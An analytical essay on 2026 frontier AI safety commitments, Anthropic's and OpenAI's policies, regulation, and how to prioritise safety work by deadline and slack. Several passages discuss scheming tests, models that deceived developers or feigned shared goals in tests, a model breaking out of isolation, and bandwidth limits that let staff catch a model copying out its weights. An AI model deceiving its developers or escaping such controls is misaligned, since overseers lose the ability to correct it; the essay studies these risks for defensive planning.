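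| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | To delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic considers its current models well below the research threshold, so neither promise to delay applies yet. Even above the threshold, Anthropic has not promised to delay in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which may be the most likely situation. It also admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. The revisions since February, including version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, have kept the appendix on competitors.

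### Anthropic's reasons and GovAI's assessment

When Anthropic announced the change, it said its teams had developed better classifiers under the original policy because they needed to meet ASL-3. It also said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months, and that legislators in California, New York and the European Union had later drawn on the same ideas.

Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would be a clear event that would persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity", where its biology tests could not establish whether the risk was low or high. The results were therefore a weak argument for others to act. Meanwhile, US federal policy had moved towards competitiveness and economic growth.

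Anthropic could implement ASL-3 by itself, but higher levels might require measures that no company can carry out alone. RAND judged SL5, a security standard meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states, to be "currently not possible". A company that promised to pause until it had such security might wait for years. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would defeat the purpose of having them.

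GovAI also says the old policy could discourage a company from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger an expensive pause. OpenAI's experience fits this concern, since it announced Astra's Critical rating on the same day it declared its safeguards adequate. But it had volunteered the warning three and a half weeks earlier, which a company determined to avoid declaring the threshold crossed would not have done.

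GovAI researchers disliked Anthropic's rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. They compare three choices. Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it on paper and used the exception, or dropped it openly and explained why. They prefer the last, though they think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously, and they doubt that admitting high risk in a report would provoke the same reaction.

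GovAI also argues that Anthropic could have promised more without worrying about competitors. It could have set a minimum budget for its roadmap, or required board approval before releasing models above a certain level. This criticism is convincing because neither measure would put the company far behind its competitors. GovAI adds that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should press harder for regulation.

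GovAI also worried that other companies would follow Anthropic in weakening their promises, particularly their promises to pause. OpenAI's behaviour in August is some evidence against this, though OpenAI was rewriting its own framework at the time.

### What the Risk Reports revealed

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February. In May, METR (2026) published an outside review of the report's section on automated research, along with an updated review that anticipated changes to the public report. On 14 August, Anthropic published its second report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which raised its rating of the danger from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

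Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low" but had become less sure of it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its most concrete tests no longer register improvements in ability. The assessment covered a model called Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release.

Anthropic also disclosed that it had left its bioweapon filters off for eleven months on 133 million conversations with contractors (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The company had not noticed the gap earlier, and it retroactively revised its February judgement on known biological and chemical weapons for the worse. The failure was less dangerous than the number suggests because contractors are not the general public. It still shows that a company can announce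 a safeguard on time and leave a large part of its traffic unprotected.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he had been sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports but changed his mind. He would have expected mistakes at least this bad, but not that Anthropic would choose to reveal them all. The reports inform the public better than he and others feared, but they are weaker as deadlines because no finding in them automatically stops anything. In August, Anthropic held that its most capable models did not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in the report. That may be correct, but the policy no longer specifies a risk rating that would require a pause.

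### The criticism of Anthropic

Critics have contrasted Anthropic's warnings with its conduct. In June, it called for a global pause in AI development. Fudan University notes that it had reportedly filed for a stock market listing a few days earlier, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, and that outsiders connected its safety advocacy with the listing. Calling for a global pause while continuing its own development is consistent with version 3.0. But a company that wanted credit for caution without slowing down would do the same, so the call alone is poor evidence of Anthropic's intentions.

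In November, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the February decision. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) describes signatories ranging from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

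The range of signatories suggests that distrust of Anthropic is widespread. But they can't all want the same remedy, since some would like AI companies to slow down and others would not. Anthropic's main argument is that pausing alone might not make anyone safer, and neither the charge of inconsistency nor the number of signatures rebuts it.

### What one company achieves by waiting

Suppose five developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year. The total risk is 4.9%. If one of them stops for the year, the total falls to 3.9%. But if its users move to the other four and this raises each one's risk by a quarter, to 1.25%, the total returns to 4.9%, and the company that stopped has lost a year without reducing the total risk.

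How much competitors offset one company's precautions depends on the threat model. A person who wants help with a cyberattack can switch to another company's model, so a lone delay before release may achieve little against misuse. A company acting alone can do more about damage that its model does during training. When OpenAI isolated Astra, it reduced the chance that Astra would break out and attack someone, and no other company's model took Astra's place inside OpenAI. Competitors might train faster in response, but customers switching to them would not directly cancel the benefit.

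Anthropic's argument is therefore stronger for safeguards due at release than for those due during development, but its policy applies the same reasoning to both.

The length of the wait also matters. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, OpenAI's 27-day wait was less than a quarter of the doubling time, which a leading company can probably survive. It might not survive a pause of several years while it tried to reach SL5, and its safety researchers would then have less influence and no access to the most capable models. A company could therefore promise a limited wait, perhaps 30 days after any threshold warning, whatever its competitors do.

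Conditional promises can weaken each other. OpenAI and Anthropic can both loosen their rules in response to careless competitors, so one reckless company could lead both to do so. OpenAI would still have to stay more protective than that company, but that could be far below its original standard.

A firm promise also gives a company's engineers a date to work towards, and gives other companies a reason to believe its next promise. The industry says it wants to coordinate. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called for tools to coordinate the pace of development between companies and countries, and the frontier companies have signed a joint letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. An agreement on pace will be harder to reach if each company expects the others to rewrite their commitments when they become hard to keep.

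### Tripwires that models have already passed

Some critics think that AI models have already passed the important thresholds. They argue that a careful person writing commitments in 2020 might well have wanted to stop if an AI system deceived its developers or pretended to share their goals. Models have since done both in tests, or come close. These critics think companies should act now as if they had made that commitment, because otherwise they will always set the threshold slightly beyond what the latest model has done.

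The argument is partly right, since people do get used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them. But early thresholds were guesses, and some were poor ones, as Anthropic concluded about its first threshold for autonomous replication. If companies had stopped at every threshold imagined in 2020, they would also have stopped before researchers had models capable enough to be useful for studying scheming.

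The timing of a change to a threshold helps show whether a company has learned something or is avoiding a commitment. Anthropic downgraded its replication threshold in 2024, when models were still poor at the task. It dropped its threshold for automating entry-level research two weeks after saying it was hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached it. The second change deserves more suspicion, even if Anthropic's reasons were sincere. A company could avoid this problem by applying looser thresholds only to models it has not yet begun to train.

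### Duties that a company cannot waive

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) makes some voluntary promises legally binding. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and, as GovAI notes, report quarterly on catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than the lowest estimate of what OpenAI spent on computing power to investigate the Hugging Face hack. A fine of that size would hardly affect a company's decision about whether to delay a major model, though the prospect of a public lawsuit might.

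The European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Fines for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover. A company with $20 billion in turnover could be fined up to $600 million, which is enough to affect whether it releases a model.

In May, OpenAI (2026) responded to both sets of rules with a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold than the thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It also covers manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from the earlier framework, and loss of control, for which it sets three provisional levels. Outside rules have therefore made OpenAI consider dangers that it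 had chosen not to set thresholds for.

Under this document, OpenAI may not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable and can revise the framework. The document applies mainly to publicly deployed models, and to internal models in some cases where they might evade oversight. The promise to halt development of a Critical model is in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI says goes beyond current legal requirements in places. The commitment tested in August thus seems to have depended largely on the company keeping its word.

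The US government has shown that it can stop a release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes a June executive order that calls for voluntary government access to top models up to 30 days before release and disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which it could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

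Officials briefed selected companies on the testing process in August. According to Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), companies still did not know how long a review would take, who would carry it out, or what level of national risk would count. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay Astra. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

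The export-control order bound Anthropic in a way its own policy never had, because the company could not rewrite the order or decide for itself when it had complied. But when the government doesn't publish its standard, developers don't know which capability will trigger action or which safeguard will satisfy officials, so they can't work out when to start building the safeguard.

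## Which safety work has to start first

A company or government that knows all its deadlines still has to decide what to work on first. Slack, the time until a deadline minus the time the work will take, is often a better guide than the deadline alone, because work due much later may take so long that it should already have begun. The numbers in this example are invented and leave no margin for error.

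| Work | Due in | Time needed | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block misuse | 3 months | 2 months | 1 month |
| Weight security | 12 months | 14 months | −2 months |
| Reliable tests for scheming | 18 months | 18 months | 0 |
| Institutional reform | 60 months | 72 months | −12 months |

The classifiers are due first, but they are the only item that can wait. The reform is due in five years and will be a year late even if it starts today. Finishing the classifiers before starting anything else would make the scheming tests two months late, weight security four months late and the reform 14 months late.

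This comparison assumes that different people do the four jobs at the same time, as engineers, researchers and legislators can. A single team that had to do one job after another should start with the earliest deadline. If it started with the job that had the least slack, it would spend its first six years on the reform and deliver the classifiers last, 103 months late. In deadline order, its longest delay would be 46 months.

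### How long the real work takes

Two months is realistic for improving classifiers that already exist, but not for building the first ones. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections 20 months after it published its original policy, and building the misuse safeguards took at least seven of those months. Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that much of this work was coordination. Staff had to fit the classifiers into the company's products, deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked, and get other platforms that offered Claude to run the same protections.

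Protecting weights against the most capable states takes much longer. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Most AI companies are far from able to stop such an attack. In her talk *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3 on RAND's five-level scale, with perhaps a few starting on SL4.

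Estimates for reaching SL5 run from about two years to five. In February 2024, Ladish said in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that some of the research might take up to five years. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a two-to-three-year national programme. Thiergart and colleagues aim for 2028 or 2029 and say that this "requires starting now".

Chips and buildings are the slowest parts of SL5 to prepare. SL5 needs AI chips that keep a model's weights secret even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer. Manufacturers need years to develop such features, and a customer who asks for them after the design is settled has to wait for the next generation. The data centres need shielding to stop radio signals from leaking out, which is best built in from the start. Hiring more security engineers in the final year would not make up for starting late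 on the chips or the buildings.

RAND (2024) advises organisations that need several security levels within a few years to start the slow measures at the same time as the easier ones. Securing only the sites that run finished models may take less time. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that developers could already build such sites to SL5 using proven technology. These sites would have limited connections and fixed software, so they would not suit a company that changes its models every day.

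According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability in February 2026 that models would, within two years, reach the thresholds that require protection against states. About 14 months of that period remain. A programme that started now and took two to three years would finish roughly 10 to 22 months after the period ends. Karnofsky saw no plausible path to such protection in the time available unless Anthropic paused development or restricted it almost as severely.

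Some experts RAND interviewed doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states, while others thought SL3 measures would be enough. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage accepts that preventing theft is very hard but thinks it is sometimes worth the effort, especially for model weights.

Alignment research has no comparable estimate. Ladish points out that securing weights requires no new fundamental science, whereas alignment may. Karnofsky writes that much of the work is exploratory and that nobody can easily tell whether it will succeed. Some of the main dangers may also appear only once AI is highly advanced, which would make them hard to study beforehand.

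The 18-month figure for scheming tests is therefore the least trustworthy number in the example. If there is a 25% chance that nobody will ever find a reliable test, even the earliest start gives at most a 75% chance of having one on time. A planner who wants 90% confidence needs another safeguard as well, such as containment.

Institutional reform could plausibly take six years. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, more than four years later. The Act mostly regulates products, and changing how a country taxes income or how its government makes decisions could easily take longer. Karnofsky (2024) warns in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI* that it could take decades for experts to agree on the risks and develop mature ways of managing them.

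### What slack leaves out

Slack measures how late the work will be, but not how much harm the delay will do. Suppose each month without adequate weight security has an expected cost of $2 billion, and each month without the reform, $100 million. Finishing weight security a month sooner would then be worth 20 times as much as finishing the reform a month sooner, even though the reform has ten months less slack.

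It also matters whether people can repair the damage if the work is late. If the classifiers are late, a company can block a whole subject until they work, as Anthropic did with biology in Fable 5, but nobody can take back stolen weights. Whether a late reform does lasting damage depends on what happens in month 60. If people first notice then that they are losing influence, a year's delay may be tolerable. If they lose the power to reverse the change then, the delay could do permanent harm, and the reform might deserve to come first.

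A low chance of success makes a project less valuable. If weight security has an 80% chance of working and a particular approach to scheming tests has a 30% chance, then for the same benefit, the scheming tests are worth less than half as much. But a low chance of success can also be a reason to start sooner, because researchers may need to try several approaches. Three independent approaches, each with a 30% chance, have a 66% chance of producing at least one success. If researchers can only try them one after another, the work could take 54 months instead of 18, and slack would fall from zero to −36 months.

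The number of other people working on a problem can also change the order. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) expects that when a problem's difficulty is very uncertain, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of total effort, so each doubling of effort adds about the same amount. The benefit of one more researcher is then proportional to 1/x, where x is all the work the problem will receive before its deadline. If 200 people will work on classifiers and 20 on scheming tests, and the problems are otherwise alike, an extra person adds ten times as much to the chance of success on scheming tests as on classifiers.

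Cotton-Barratt used this model to compare work for a future in which human-level AI comes soon with work for one in which it comes later:

value of early work / value of later work = (ratio of the probabilities) × (ratio of how relevant today's work will be) × (total later work / total early work)

A few of his colleagues estimated the three factors, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. The product is 3.3, so extra work for the early scenario was about three times as valuable as extra work for the later one, even though the early scenario was much less likely. The result depends heavily on the last factor, for which the estimates ran from 1.4 to 30. Those extremes give products of about 0.5 and 10. In a second model, in which work done now attracts more people later, work for the later scenario was about 50% more valuable.

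The estimates are out of date, since "soon" meant before 2035, but the reasoning still applies when the date of reaching a threshold is uncertain. If a model might reach it in either one year or five, people will have four more years to prepare in the second case. Work that would help in the first case therefore deserves more attention than the probability of that case alone suggests.

### Work that serves several deadlines

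| Work | Threat models it helps with |
|---|---|
| Weight security | Weapons misuse, cyberattack, autonomous replication, scheming, automated AI research |
| Monitoring and incident response | The same five |
| Tests for scheming | Scheming, automated AI research and, in part, autonomous replication |
| Faster patching | Cyberattack and autonomous replication |
| Screening of DNA orders | Weapons misuse |
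| Tax reform | Gradual disempowerment |

Safety work that guards against several threats has to be ready in time for the earliest one. It is also a safer investment when nobody knows which threat will arrive first. A country that spends its whole safety budget on DNA screening gains little if the first disaster is a cyberattack, but better security for model weights would make both biological attacks and cyberattacks less likely.

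Thiergart and colleagues note that defences against foreign spies overlap substantially with defences against a model that tries to escape. One example is a limit on how fast data can leave the building. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and the connection carries at most one megabyte per second, copying them out takes at least 23 days. Staff have that long to notice the copying, whether a spy or the model itself is doing it.

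Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, thinks misuse and misalignment overlap so much that researchers should stop dividing risks into these two categories. As AI systems become more independent, he argues, misusing one will mostly mean telling it to do something harmful, after which it may behave much like a misaligned system. Developers can use much of the same equipment to monitor both. Detecting a hidden trigger that an attacker has planted in a model is also technically similar to detecting whether a model will turn against its developer when circumstances change.

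The overlap is weaker in policy. Ngo's example is biological weapons, which both terrorists and governments might build. Someone worried about terrorists may want to restrict open-weight models, while someone worried about governments, which will have powerful AI anyway, may want open models so that more people can work on defences.

Incident response is useful in almost every case because the first steps are similar whoever caused the harm. Staff have to find the affected systems, stop the model, cancel stolen passwords and warn other organisations. OpenAI was slow to discover its own agents' role in the Hugging Face attack, which shows how much time a company can lose without good procedures. Incident response depends mostly on people and practice, so a company can probably improve it much faster than it can build a secure data centre.

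Work that serves several deadlines can still crowd out more useful work. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic's focus on stopping theft of model weights led it to neglect many small, unglamorous security improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks. Small companies face a harder choice. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter describes a developer with about 30 staff who might have to stop all other work to meet the security requirements. Shared, ready-made security tools would shorten the lead time for every company that used them.

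### The dispute over priorities

The case for putting misuse first is that people are already using AI to do harm. Criminals used AI agents to attack real organisations in autumn 2026, while no AI system has tried to take over a country. Developers can also see whether their safeguards work, because attackers keep testing them. Karnofsky thinks some of what Anthropic learned from blocking jailbreaks will help against more serious dangers. But he is unsure that the effort was worthwhile, and he doesn't count chemical and biological weapons made by novices among the very worst risks.

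People who put misalignment first point out that society can usually recover from a crime, but a successful AI takeover might leave nobody able to correct the mistake. They can accept that misuse is more likely this year and still think misalignment deserves more effort. But nobody knows which misalignment research will help. Cotton-Barratt calls this problem nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to prepare for the form it will take.

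A third group would start with institutions because they change slowly. If legislators wait until most people feel the effects of AI, the law may come years too late. But a legislature that acts early may write poor rules for a technology it doesn't yet understand. Karnofsky notes that revising a law means another political fight, while a company can revise its own policy at any time. He suggests starting with modest measures, such as requiring companies to publish their safety practices or setting up expert agencies with limited powers. These build knowledge and staff without committing to detailed rules too soon.

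Others want to slow AI development, which could push back every deadline. In the example, a 12-month delay to all four deadlines would raise slack from 1, −2, 0 and −12 months to 13, 10, 12 and 0, so all the work could finish on time. A real delay would help less if it covered only some developers or if safety teams stopped work too. It might also barely move the deadline for institutional reform, because businesses could keep replacing people with the AI they already had.

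Karnofsky opposes a commitment by one company to pause regardless of what others do. He believes some competitors close behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity. He also argues that delaying AI until risk management is mature could mean waiting for decades. He works for Anthropic and is married to its president, so he has a financial interest in the question. His argument is still a serious objection to a pause by one company, but it is a weaker objection to a limited delay that governments enforce on everyone.

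The four groups draw on the same money, computing power and political attention, but mostly need different staff, so a government can begin drafting laws while a company orders chips. If funds are short, the case is strongest for starting with the slow parts of weight security. They guard against five of the six threats, theft is irreversible, and engineers know how to do much of the work. Research on detecting scheming should start at the same time, because nobody knows how long it will take and money alone may not speed it up later. Classifiers still need constant maintenance, but leading companies have already built them.

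Companies can start work on weight security now without yet working under its strictest rules. The task force behind the SL5 standard wants them to be able to activate full protection within six months of deciding to. They would do the slow preparation first and accept most of the inconvenience only if they needed full protection. Nevo recommends the same approach for the whole country, though the full-scale data centres in his plan would cost tens of billions of dollars.

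### Whether deadlines mislead

Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that models would cross. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections as a precaution, and nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If danger rises smoothly, a deadline may wrongly suggest that the situation goes from safe to disastrous in a day.

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 0.01% in the first month and rises by 0.01 percentage points every month until a safeguard removes it.

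| Safeguard ready after | Total risk before then |
|---|---|
| 10 months | About 0.55% |
| 12 months | About 0.78% |
| 14 months | About 1.05% |
| 18 months | About 1.71% |

The deadline is partly a decision about how much risk to take. A planner might choose month 12 because 0.12% is the highest monthly risk they will accept, while a more cautious planner might choose month 6. Since nothing special happens in month 12, finishing two months early reduces the total risk, and a safeguard that arrives two months late is still well worth having. Negative slack is therefore a reason to hurry or to limit what the model can do in the meantime.

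Exposure to the danger often rises suddenly even when ability rises smoothly. It can jump on the day a developer publishes a model's weights, or the day staff give an AI agent access to the company's systems. The developer chooses when to take these steps, so the safeguards for them have definite deadlines.

Deadlines can also encourage people to leave work until the last moment. People can easily mistake the latest start date for the recommended one, and a manager who sees a month of slack may use it for other work. Anthropic's experience suggests that a deadline's effect depends on whether the goal seems achievable. Karnofsky reports that the ASL-3 deadline created urgency because staff could see how to meet it, but that the requirements for the next level were so daunting that the urgency disappeared. Staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements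 and hope that the deadline was far away.

Painter has seen the opposite problem in companies without such commitments, where leaders think of safety work as pleasant but unrelated to the main business. He finds that companies hire more safety and security staff once they have written down what they will need and when. Removing deadlines would probably delay the work further.

A better remedy is to divide distant goals into steps that people can finish soon. For SL5, a company could set one date for agreeing on security features with a chip maker, another for choosing a site, and another for running a small model there. If it missed the first date, it would know within months that the whole project was late, while it still had time to change its plans.
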